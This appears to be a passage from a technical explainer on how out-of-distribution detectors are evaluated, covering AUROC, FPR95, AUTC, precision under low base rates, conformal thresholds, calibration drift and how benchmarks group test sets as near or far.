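Detectors with the same AUROC can have ROC curves of very different shapes. Three of the nine detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated have an AUROC of 84.68%, including the two from the previous section whose order depends on the version of FPR95.

Normal distributions make it possible to calculate an example. If ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have mean d and standard deviation s, then AUROC = Φ(d / √(1 + s²)). The detector in the previous section's worked example had d = 2 and s = 2. Compare it with a detector that has d = 1.2 and s = 1:

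| OOD scores | AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 81% | 43% | 90% |
| mean 1.2, standard deviation 1 | 80% | 67% | 67% |

The two ROC curves cross at a false alarm rate of 34% and a detection rate of 79%. The detector with widely spread scores catches more OOD images to the left of that point, and the other detector catches more to the right. AUROC combines the differences on both sides, while each version of FPR95 measures one point near an end of the curve. If one curve lay above the other everywhere, all three metrics would rank its detector higher, so the curves must cross if the metrics rank the detectors differently.

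Results on real images show the same pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several detectors on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six test sets, with ID as the positive class. MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree on OOD images, and EBO, which computes an "energy" score from the logits, had nearly the same AUROC (83.9% and 83.8%). But at 5% false alarms, MCD missed 73% of OOD images and EBO missed 50%. The two versions of AUPR also rank them differently, with AUPR-Out higher for EBO (85.1% against 80.5%) and AUPR-In higher for MCD (83.4% against 77.2%). These results fit EBO being better at high thresholds, where false alarms are rare, and MCD at low ones, a difference that AUROC alone doesn't show.

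*OOD-RL-Bench* has an example with the OOD-positive version of FPR95. It tests detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or an engine that ignores commands. For eight of the nine, the detector with the best AUROC also has the best FPR95. The exception is a fault that exaggerates the lander's movement whenever the program commands the main engine to fire. On that fault, PEDM, which predicts the lander's next state and measures the prediction error, has the best AUROC, 0.636, and an FPR95 of 0.876. A detector based on statistics of the last few time steps has a better FPR95, 0.764, although its AUROC is 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

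A detector can be no better than guessing on AUROC and clearly better on FPR95 if its scores under the fault have about the same average as the clean scores but vary less. With normal distributions, d = −0.03 and s = 0.42 give an AUROC of 0.489 and an OOD-positive FPR95 of 0.764. Very few of the fault's scores are low, so a threshold that catches 95% of them still leaves about a quarter of the clean scores unflagged. Very few are high either, so at 5% false alarms the detector would miss nearly all of them. The better FPR95 is therefore a poor reason to choose it, and neither detector is much use against this fault.

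A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when it is set to catch most of a fault. For the stuck engine, the same detector is best on both metrics. It estimates how common the lander's current state was in normal flight, and its AUROC of 0.919 would count as excellent on the scale of Hendrycks and Gimpel. But to catch 95% of the fault's time steps, it would have to raise false alarms on 51% of the clean ones. Most scores under the fault are well above the clean scores, but a small group is mixed in with them.

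### AUTC, a measure of the gap between scores

Three of the other simulated detectors of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues have an AUROC of 100%, so in each case every OOD score is higher than every ID score. They differ greatly in the size of the gap between the two groups. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider a wide gap an advantage, because it leaves more room for choosing a threshold, and AUROC can't show it. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1. The tester plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves:

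AUTC = (area under the false alarm curve + area under the miss curve) / 2

Lower values are better, and the ideal of 0 requires a score of 0 for every ID image and 1 for every OOD image. Among the nine simulated detectors, two with strongly separated scores are clearly the best by this measure, and the worst has an AUROC above 95%.

The formula can be simplified. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false alarm curve is the mean ID score, and the area under the miss curve is one minus the mean OOD score. Therefore:

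AUTC = (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)) / 2

So AUTC depends only on the distance between the two means and doesn't directly measure how much the distributions overlap. Suppose one detector gives every ID image a score of 0.5 and every OOD image 0.6. It makes no errors at a threshold of 0.55, and its AUTC is 45%. A second detector scores 20% of ID images and 60% of OOD images as 1, and the rest as 0. At any threshold between 0 and 1, it has 20% false alarms and 40% misses. Its AUTC is 30%, which is better than the first detector's, even though the first can separate the images perfectly.

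Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge three limits of AUTC: it needs scores between 0 and 1, its value changes when the scores are rescaled, and it weights both kinds of error equally. The sensitivity to rescaling is the most serious. In the example with nine images, squaring every score raises AUTC from 36% to 40%, although the images stay in the same order and thresholds can still flag exactly the same sets of images. Detectors that output distances or logits first need a conversion to the range from 0 to 1. If the conversion maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, one image with an extreme score can squeeze all the other scores together.

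ODIN shows that the raw gap can have little to do with performance. The version that Liang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax. With ten classes, even a logit 20 points above all the others then gives a top probability of only 0.102, compared with 0.1 when all the logits are equal. Without further rescaling, all the images have nearly the same score, and AUTC would be close to 50%, the value for a random detector. ODIN still ordered 99.1% of the pairs correctly.

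Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried AUTC on real detectors, comparing ODIN with SNGP, a type of network designed to be less certain the further an input is from its training data. They left whether better separation helps in practice to future work. *Bounded AUKS* (Zhang and Du, 2026) provides some evidence from ten detectors that look for defects in photographs of industrial products. Its metric, AUKS, is the area between the detection rate and the false alarm rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. AUKS equals 1 − 2 × AUTC, so the two always rank detectors identically. SuperSimpleNet came first by AUKS on both datasets but only sixth and ninth by AUROC. EfficientAD-M came third by AUROC on one dataset, with 98.3%, but eighth by AUKS. Zhang and Du conclude that full-range AUKS matches the visible quality of the results poorly because it includes many thresholds at which the detector flags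 almost everything or almost nothing.

To fix this, they average the difference between the two rates over a narrower range of thresholds, derived from the normal images alone. The range starts somewhat above the median normal score and ends where the estimated false alarm rate is 1%. Shifting all scores or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the result, because the range moves with them, but squaring them still can. The evidence that this bounded version is better comes largely from a few cases judged by eye. For images of cashews, three detectors had AUROCs between 95.1% and 95.4%, and the one that outlined the defects most cleanly had the lowest AUROC but the highest bounded score.

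### Does the gap matter if the threshold can be calibrated?

If the tester can calibrate the threshold on representative ID images, the size of the gap between ID and OOD scores makes no difference. Suppose AUROC is 100% and the threshold is the score that 5% of ID images exceed. Every OOD image is above that threshold, whether the gap is 0.001 or 0.9. A small calibration sample makes the false alarm rate less certain, but that uncertainty also depends on the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

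The gap can matter if the scores change after calibration, for example because a new camera raises all of them slightly. A shift of 0.01 would be harmless with a gap of 0.5 but could ruin a detector with a gap of 0.001. The gap must be judged relative to the shift, because multiplying all scores by 100 enlarges both equally and makes the detector no more robust. AUTC instead compares the distance between the means with the length of the scale, which doesn't account for the size of likely shifts. Setting the threshold on images from one camera and measuring the errors on images from another would test robustness more directly.

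A detector's threshold can be badly set even when its ranking is good, as with PEDM in *OOD-RL-Bench*. PEDM has the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but takes an average of 272 time steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm after a fault begins. The detector based on recent statistics has an average AUROC of 0.839 and takes 49 steps. PEDM is slow because its threshold is the highest score seen in clean validation data, which most scores under a fault don't reach until late in the run, if at all. For a fault that exaggerates all of the lander's movements, PEDM's AUROC is 0.927, and a threshold that caught 95% of the fault's time steps would flag only 17% of the clean ones. Yet the alarm came after 297 steps. A lower threshold would give earlier alarms but more false ones. The problem would have been visible at the far left of the ROC curve, where false alarms are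 close to zero, but it did not show in the area under the whole curve.

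## What would these rates mean for a detector in use?

The false alarm rate and the detection rate don't depend on the mix of ID and OOD images in a test. But the operator of a detector in use wants to know how many alarms to expect and how many of those will be correct. Both numbers depend on the base rate, the share of inputs that are OOD.

### From rates to alarms

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 50%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector catches 50 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 50 of the 545 alarms, or about 9%, are right. With π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

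precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Catching more OOD inputs would not help much. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 17% of its alarms would be right. Precision is much more sensitive to the base rate and the false alarm rate, as this table shows for a detection rate of 50%:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 99.8% |
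| 10% | 53% | 85% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 34% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 33% |

If a fraction π of inputs are OOD, and a detector flags a fraction D of the OOD inputs and a fraction F of the in-distribution inputs, then the ratio of correct to false alarms is πD / ((1 − π)F). When 1% of inputs are OOD, D must be 99 times F for half of the alarms to be correct. A detector that catches half of the OOD inputs would therefore need a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

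The table keeps the detection rate fixed, but raising a detector's threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. For the detector in the earlier worked example (ID scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, OOD scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2), cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% reduces detection from 57% to 29%. At a base rate of 1%, precision still rises from 10% to 75%.

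The two versions of FPR95 also lead to very different numbers of alarms. The ODIN paper reports 34.7% for MSP, which is the share of out-of-distribution inputs missed at a 5% false alarm rate. At a base rate of 1% out-of-distribution inputs, 12% of alarms at this setting are right. Hendrycks and colleagues report a similar 34.9%, but this is the false alarm rate when 95% of out-of-distribution inputs are detected. At the same base rate, less than 3% of those alarms are right.

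*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, a single detector has a precision of 57% and an ensemble of detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. By these figures, the ensemble catches only about 6% more generated images than the single detector.

Precision measured at one base rate is a poor guide to precision at another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the items were of the kind it was meant to detect. Precision was 100% on the first pool, 91% on the second and 18% on the third, where the formula predicted 17.7%. The first pool contained only items of that kind, so false alarms were impossible and the 100% precision isn't evidence that the detector is good.

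### Scores that count only low false alarm rates

When OOD inputs are rare, only the far left of the ROC curve matters, and some tests score only that part. One is the FAIR Universe challenge, described by Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*. Its data are simulated maps of the matter in the universe, as astronomers infer it from slight distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies. Some test maps come from simulations with different physical assumptions, and entrants have to detect these without having seen any examples. The score is the average detection rate at 100 false alarm rates:

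score = (D(F_1) + … + D(F_100)) / 100

The rates F_1 to F_100 run from 0.001 to 0.05. Dai and colleagues chose this range because a false alarm rate corresponds to the significance level of a scientific test, where 0.05 is weak evidence and 0.001 is a strict standard. The rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each about 4% higher than the one before, which gives more weight to the strict end. Half of them are below 0.007, compared with about an eighth if the steps were equal.

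Random scores get 0.0128, roughly the average of the 100 false alarm rates. The best of three baselines gets 0.214, so it catches about a fifth of the OOD maps on average. It uses a traditional statistic that measures how clumpy matter is at different scales. A neural network gets 0.105, although it estimated the properties of the simulated universe much better than that statistic did. In November 2026, a follow-up by Dai and colleagues gave results for the estimation task but not yet for OOD detection.

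This score can distinguish between detectors with nearly equal AUROCs. The previous section compared two detectors, one with an AUROC of 81% and widely spread OOD scores, the other with an AUROC of 80% and narrowly spread ones. They would get 0.42 and 0.13 on the FAIR Universe formula. The drawback is that very low false alarm rates are hard to measure. With 9,000 ID images, the threshold for a rate of 0.1% depends on the nine images with the highest scores.

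### Choosing a threshold without OOD data

The simplest way to set a threshold before seeing any OOD inputs is to cut off the top 5% of ID scores, as in the ID-positive FPR95, or whatever other share the operator can tolerate. These scores should come from held-out inputs. Training inputs tend to score lower than new ID inputs, so a threshold based on them would be too low and would cause extra false alarms.

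The alternative from DeVries and Taylor, mentioned earlier, uses misclassified ID images as stand-ins for OOD images. They chose the threshold that best separates these from correctly classified images and used it for OOD detection. The detection error of their own detector, which trains the network to output a confidence value, rose from 9.7% to 10.6% with one network design and from 10.9% to 12.7% with another, a larger rise than for MSP.

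DeVries and Taylor call the stand-ins conservative, because in all their tests the resulting threshold flagged more images than the best OOD threshold would have. But the method doesn't hold the false alarm rate at a chosen level. It also needs enough misclassified images, and their CIFAR-10 classifiers got only 3% to 5% of test images wrong.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal calibration is a version of the quantile method with a small correction that makes it exact for any number of held-out inputs. Given n calibration scores from ID inputs, each new input gets a p-value:

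p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the chosen false alarm rate. If the new input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) gives a simple example with 19 calibration scores and an α of 5%. The threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, and a new score from the same source has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. With fewer than 19 scores, p can't be as low as 5%, so the detector never raises an alarm.

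*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that this guarantee applies to new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, which must be separate from the training data. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, so an operator with an unlucky set can have too many false alarms for as long as they keep that threshold. It doesn't cover the detection rate or the share of alarms that are right.

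Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, show how much luck matters. For one fixed calibration set, the true false alarm rate follows a known distribution:

F ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down

Results on SVHN with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each fitted the formula closely. For an α of 5%, the true rate has a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 calibration inputs. With 19 inputs, the true rate still averages 5%, but it exceeds 10% for about one calibration set in seven.

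Bates and colleagues also give a stricter correction that makes the guarantee hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 99%, but causes the detector to miss some outliers. Novello and colleagues applied the same idea to the false alarm rates used to compute AUROC in the OpenOOD benchmark. At 99% confidence, AUROC fell by roughly one to two points, for example from 87.7% to 86.6% for MSP on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The corrected AUROC is a cautious bound, not a better estimate, but the size of the correction matters because the best methods often lead by a fraction of a point.

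An operator who cares about precision can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which takes a batch of m inputs and the highest acceptable rate, q. It sorts the inputs by p-value from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq / m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets.

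The procedure doesn't require the base rate, because the cut-off automatically becomes stricter when few inputs in the batch look unusual. But it can require many calibration inputs. To flag ten inputs out of 1,000 with a q of 10%, all ten p-values must be 0.001 or lower, which requires at least 999 calibration inputs.

### One run, many chances for a false alarm

A detector that checks a video or a robot many times in one run can raise many false alarms even if its false alarm rate per check is low. If the checks were independent, a rate of 1% per check would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of runs of 100 checks. In practice, successive scores are usually similar, so false alarms come in clusters and fewer runs have any.

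Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a failure detector on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. With part of the image blacked out, the detector had an AUROC of 0.972 for telling the steps just before a failure from earlier steps in the same failed runs. They set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with unaltered images. On those same runs, it gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run, although warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because the robot failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images in the main experiment.

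Calibrating on whole runs fixes this. The 19 scores in the surgical study are the highest from each of 19 successful runs, so its 5% is the chance of at least one false alarm during a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses the highest score of each run but takes the 90th percentile, so about one successful run in ten would have a false alarm.

### When ordinary inputs change

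All of these methods assume that future ID inputs will resemble the calibration inputs. In the earlier worked example, a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. If a new camera raises the scores of ordinary images by half a standard deviation, the same threshold gives 13% false alarms, and a shift of a full standard deviation gives 26%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured such a change with detectors that read a language model's internal signals to flag unwanted prompts. The detectors look for something other than new classes, but their thresholds come from ordinary inputs in the same way. Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 ordinary prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then counted false alarms on 500 ordinary prompts that real users had typed, from a dataset called ToxicChat. For comparison,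 they also set thresholds on other ToxicChat prompts. The results for one detector, MTK, were:

| Language model | False alarms, threshold from curated prompts | False alarms, threshold from real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% |

MTK's false alarm rate stayed close to 5% on held-out curated prompts, so the original calibration had worked for the kind of data it used. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the measured rate to about 9%, but all four rates in the middle column are higher. Calibrating on an equally small sample of real users' prompts also gave fewer false alarms than calibrating on curated ones, so the number of prompts doesn't explain the gap.

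The other four detectors in the study had similar problems. On WildChat, a second set of real users' prompts, thresholds set on curated prompts gave false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. Software labeled the WildChat prompts as ordinary, so a few of those alarms may have been correct. For MTK and one other detector, part of the reason is that the reference data included other prompts from the same curated collection as the calibration prompts. The calibration prompts therefore resembled the reference data unusually closely and got low scores, which made the threshold too low.

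If 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution and the detector catches half of them, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 27.2% would reduce precision from 9% to under 2%.

The same limit applies to studies of robots. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrated failure detectors on 50 successful runs and kept the thresholds when they moved objects or changed the objects' appearance or the background. They state that the conformal guarantee covers only successful runs under the original conditions. In one test with changed backgrounds, a detector based on distance from familiar features had an AUROC of 0.948, but the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it passed was only 68%. With that AUROC, some threshold must have given an average of at least 84%, so the detector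 ranked runs well but its threshold was badly placed. It either caught fewer than 40% of failures or raised false alarms on more than 60% of successful runs, but the published figures don't show which.

Calibrating on deliberately altered runs can help. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions to the calibration runs of a robot failure detector. On a real robot with one of two controllers, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from 0.41 to 0.45. Also adding such runs to the training data raised it to 0.54. But flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

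Neither robot study reports how much the false alarm rate changed, so the prompt study is more direct evidence of drift. Its results also suggest recalibrating on recent inputs from where the detector is used. Someone must first remove any OOD inputs from that sample, since their high scores would raise the threshold. Recalibration also can't restore lost detection. In the earlier example, if ID scores rise by one standard deviation and OOD scores stay the same, returning to 5% false alarms lowers the detection rate from 57% to 37%.

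## What makes a test set near or far?

Because some OOD datasets are much harder to detect than others, most benchmarks divide their OOD test sets into near-OOD sets, which are closer to the ID data by some criterion, and far-OOD sets, which are further from it. The criterion can be the kind of shift, the difficulty for detectors, or a measured distance between datasets. These criteria sometimes give different groupings, so the same dataset can be near-OOD in one paper and far-OOD in another.

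### Sorting by kind of shift

In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues call a test set near if it differs from the ID data only by semantic shift, and far if it also has an obvious covariate shift. The same set can therefore be near for one ID dataset and far for another. If the ID dataset is MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, then FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, is near because it has a similar background style, and CIFAR-10 is far. If the ID dataset is CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST is far.

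Few pairs of datasets differ only by semantic shift. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 almost do, because both are subsets of Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. Their images share a source and format and differ mainly in class, so CIFAR-100 is near for a CIFAR-10 classifier. TinyImageNet is also near for CIFAR-10, but its images are shrunken ImageNet photographs, so they differ in source as well as class.

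Other fields have adapted the idea to their own data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines near as unseen classes from the same dataset, such as diseased tissue when the model has seen only healthy tissue, and far as images from a different dataset. Near is the clinically relevant case here, since a hospital wants to catch diseases that were missing from the training data. For text, *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four levels:

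- close: held-out classes from the same broad category as the training classes
- mid: classes from other categories in the same dataset
- far: a dataset on a different subject
- very far: computer-generated gibberish

The close level exists only for datasets whose labels form a hierarchy.

### Sorting by difficulty

OpenOOD v1.5 uses different criteria to separate near and far test sets for CIFAR and ImageNet. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues group test sets by image content. Near sets contain specific objects, as CIFAR does, while far sets contain digits, textures or scenes. They considered this impractical for ImageNet, because its thousand classes are so diverse that it is hard to say which other classes are close to them. Instead, they looked at how well detectors did on each OOD dataset and put the difficult ones in the near group.

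| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | image content |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | image content |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | detector performance |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | detector performance |

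ImageNet-1K is the usual thousand-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of those classes. SSB-hard contains 980 other classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO is a small, hand-checked set. Places365 contains scenes, iNaturalist contains nature photographs, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs.

The 2022 OpenOOD paper classed only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far from ImageNet, so iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were near. Under the new criterion in OpenOOD v1.5, both are far. A near-OOD result for ImageNet from 2022 therefore can't be compared with one from v1.5, even if the detector and the metric are the same.

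Sorting test sets by difficulty is also circular. Zhang and colleagues point out that AUROC is often much lower on the near sets than on the far sets, and take this to mean that the two groups differ in difficulty for all detectors. But they had sorted the ImageNet datasets by detector performance, so the gap there can't show that similarity to the ID classes makes a set hard.

The near and far groups are still useful for measuring things the sorting didn't determine, such as how much each detector's AUROC differs between them. All 26 detectors with ImageNet-1K results in the v1.5 paper have a higher average AUROC on the far sets than on the near sets, by 2.9 to 23.2 points. The gap is smallest for RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the network's features before computing a score, and largest for CIDER, which changes how the network is trained.

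It is also unclear whether the order holds for detectors and classifiers that were not used to sort the test sets. On ImageNet-200, 32 of 33 detectors do better on the far sets. The exception, RankFeat, has an AUROC of 56.9% on the near sets and 38.2% on the far sets, the latter worse than random guessing.

Detectors can be compared on the near sets too, since you can't tell which detector is best on a set just from knowing that the set is hard. But if a set is in the near group because one family of detectors failed on it, the comparison may be slightly biased toward detectors that work differently.

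The CIFAR groups allow a fairer test of whether far sets are easier, because Zhang and colleagues based them on image content. They expected the far images to be easier to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, 32 of 34 detectors have a higher AUROC on the far sets. With CIFAR-100, only 18 do, although the far sets are the same. The other 16 do better on the near sets, 11 of them by more than a percentage point. MSP, for example, has an AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets.

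When a detector trains on extra outlier images, its near and far scores depend partly on which images are used. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, scores 88.3% on the near sets for CIFAR-100 and 81.4% on the far sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near-set score to the training outliers, which resemble TinyImageNet, one of the two near sets. That can't explain the result for MSP, which uses no outliers.

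### Near shift and semantic shift

Papers that use the v1.5 datasets describe the groups in different ways. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) says the ImageNet groups reflect detection difficulty. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says near sets have semantic shifts and far sets have more pronounced covariate shifts, for both CIFAR and ImageNet-200. This second description is close to the 2022 definition, but it isn't how the ImageNet groups were formed.

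Every OOD set in the table has semantic shift, including far sets such as SVHN, because none of them is meant to show the ID classes. The near/far distinction is therefore not one between semantic and covariate shift. "Semantic shift" means only that the class is new, whereas "near" is a judgement about the total distance or difficulty. ImageNet-OOD, for example, was designed to isolate semantic shift rather than to collect the hardest images.

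Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the distinction precise. They treat an image x as a function of its semantic content s and its covariate content c, such as style or lighting, while the label y depends only on s:

x = f(s, c), y = g(s)

An image shows semantic shift when its semantic content, s, lies outside the range of the training data, and covariate shift when its other features, c, do. It can therefore be far from the training data in s, c or both. A photograph of a gasket, which has been given as an example of a large semantic shift from ImageNet-1K, may look just like an ordinary ImageNet photograph in every other respect.

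*COOkeD* (2025) adopts the 2022 definition and says that the added covariate shift makes far sets easier to distinguish. But the content of those sets is usually also further from the ID classes, so comparing near and far averages can't separate the two effects.

### Measuring the distance with CLIP

Another option is to measure how far each test set is from the ID data using a model other than the classifier under test, usually CLIP. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained on a very large number of captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Pictures of similar things also tend to get similar embeddings, so the distance between embeddings can measure how different two pictures are.

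*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for models that locate objects in photographs, removed images that contained ID objects and split the rest into near and far sets. It then used CLIP embeddings to measure how similar each set was to the ID images, and on that basis proposed three groups, called near, far and farther.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, let the distances themselves determine the groups. For each OOD dataset, they compute four numbers from the embeddings:

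- The Fréchet distance treats each dataset as a Gaussian cloud and compares the centres and shapes of the two clouds.
- The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the similarity of images within each dataset with their similarity across the two datasets.
- The image-centroid distance is the average distance from an OOD image to the centre of the nearest ID class.
- The text distance is the average distance from an OOD image to the nearest ID class name, which CLIP's text network reads in 80 different phrasings.

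They then put the four numbers on a common scale and apply k-means clustering, which divides the datasets into a chosen number of groups so that each dataset is close to the average of its own group. They chose three groups: near, mid and far.

The results for two ID datasets show how much the near and far groups depend on the choice of ID dataset. Lower numbers mean that a test set is closer to the ID dataset, and the first row gives the values for the ID dataset's own test images.

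| Test images | Fréchet distance from CIFAR-10 | Centroid distance from CIFAR-10 | Group | Fréchet distance from TinyImageNet | Centroid distance from TinyImageNet | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test images | 0.003 | 0.63 | ID | 0.004 | 0.63 | ID |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.81 | near | 0.22 | 0.80 | near |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.49 | 0.84 | mid | 0.38 | 0.71 | near |
| SVHN | 0.70 | 0.86 | mid | 0.79 | 0.87 | far |
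| Textures | 0.67 | 1.06 | far | 0.47 | 0.93 | mid |
| Places365 | 0.64 | 1.15 | far | 0.39 | 0.98 | mid |

SVHN is a mid set for CIFAR-10 and a far set for TinyImageNet because its position relative to the other sets changes, although its own distances hardly do. Measured from CIFAR-10, SVHN has the largest Fréchet distance, but Places365 and Textures are much further from the class centres. Measured from TinyImageNet, those two are closer on both measures, which leaves SVHN relatively far away. Because the method scales each distance across all the candidate datasets, adding or removing one could move another to a different group.

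The individual distances can also contradict the final groups. For CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet is a near set and SVHN, which contains house numbers, is a far one, but TinyImageNet has the larger centroid distance (0.93 versus 0.86). TinyImageNet is in the near group because its Fréchet distance (0.32) and KID are low.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier checked how much their result depends on their choices. The datasets fall in a similar order under three versions of CLIP for every distance except the text distance, for which two versions gave partly opposite orders for CIFAR-100. Dropping any one of the four distances changes the overall order only slightly. The case for three groups is weaker, because three groups scored 0.46 on average on a measure of how well separated the groups are, compared with 0.45 for two, and the same procedure gave two groups on ImageNet.

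However, adding a middle group does affect which detectors come out best. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, when the test sets were split into near and far, eight detectors were statistically tied for best on the far sets. When they were split into near, mid and far, one detector was best on the mid sets and two others tied for best on the far sets.

None of these checks shows that CLIP distance predicts difficulty for the classifier under test. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that a classifier that relies on texture or background may confidently mislabel images that are far away by CLIP distance, if they share a texture with an ID class. CLIP is also weak at fine distinctions, such as between aircraft models or between a clean part and a scratched one, so it can place very different test sets close together. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest grouping the sets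 by how detectors perform on held-out models and comparing those groups with the CLIP groups. This test would also show whether difficulty on some models predicts difficulty on others, which is an assumption behind the v1.5 sorting.

### Shift in small steps

Long and colleagues grade individual images instead of grouping whole datasets, because no particular amount of difference makes an image OOD. They compare the problem to the paradox of the heap, in which no particular grain of sand marks the point where a heap stops being one. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, grades images from ImageNet-21K by their distance from ImageNet-1K, with separate grades for semantic and covariate shift.

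To separate semantic shift from covariate shift, Long and colleagues split each CLIP embedding into a semantic half and a covariate half. They learn the split from text, because it is easy to change one part of a phrase and keep the rest. In each training step, they take a phrase with a class name and a style, then change only the class name to make one variant and only the style to make another. They adjust a rotation of the embedding so that a new class name changes mostly the semantic half and a new style changes mostly the covariate half. Since CLIP gives matching embeddings to pictures and their captions, they apply the same rotation to images.

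The split was tested by classifying ImageNet-1K images with the full embedding and with each half. Accuracy was 70.1% with the full embedding, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. Guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1%, so the covariate half contains some information about the class, but most of that information is in the semantic half, as intended.

The semantic shift of a test image is the distance from its semantic half to the tenth closest semantic half among the ImageNet-1K images. Using the tenth closest instead of the closest makes the measure less sensitive to odd images. Covariate shift is measured the same way with the other half. Dividing each scale into eight levels gives 64 subsets, and each serves in turn as the OOD set for detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier.

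Two numbers describe how a detector responds. Let x_i be its average AUROC at level i of one kind of shift, and x̄ the mean over the eight levels. The correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between x_i and i, and shows how steadily AUROC rises or falls. The sensitivity is the steepness of the best-fitting straight line, in points of AUROC per level:

sensitivity = | Σ (x_i − x̄)(i − 4.5) | / Σ (i − 4.5)²

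The table gives the sensitivities with a plus sign where AUROC rises with the shift and a minus sign where it falls. The last column comes from a second test, on computer-generated images.

| Detector | Per semantic level | Per covariate level, real images | Per covariate level, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +1.71 |
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +0.75 |
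| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +0.72 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.91 |
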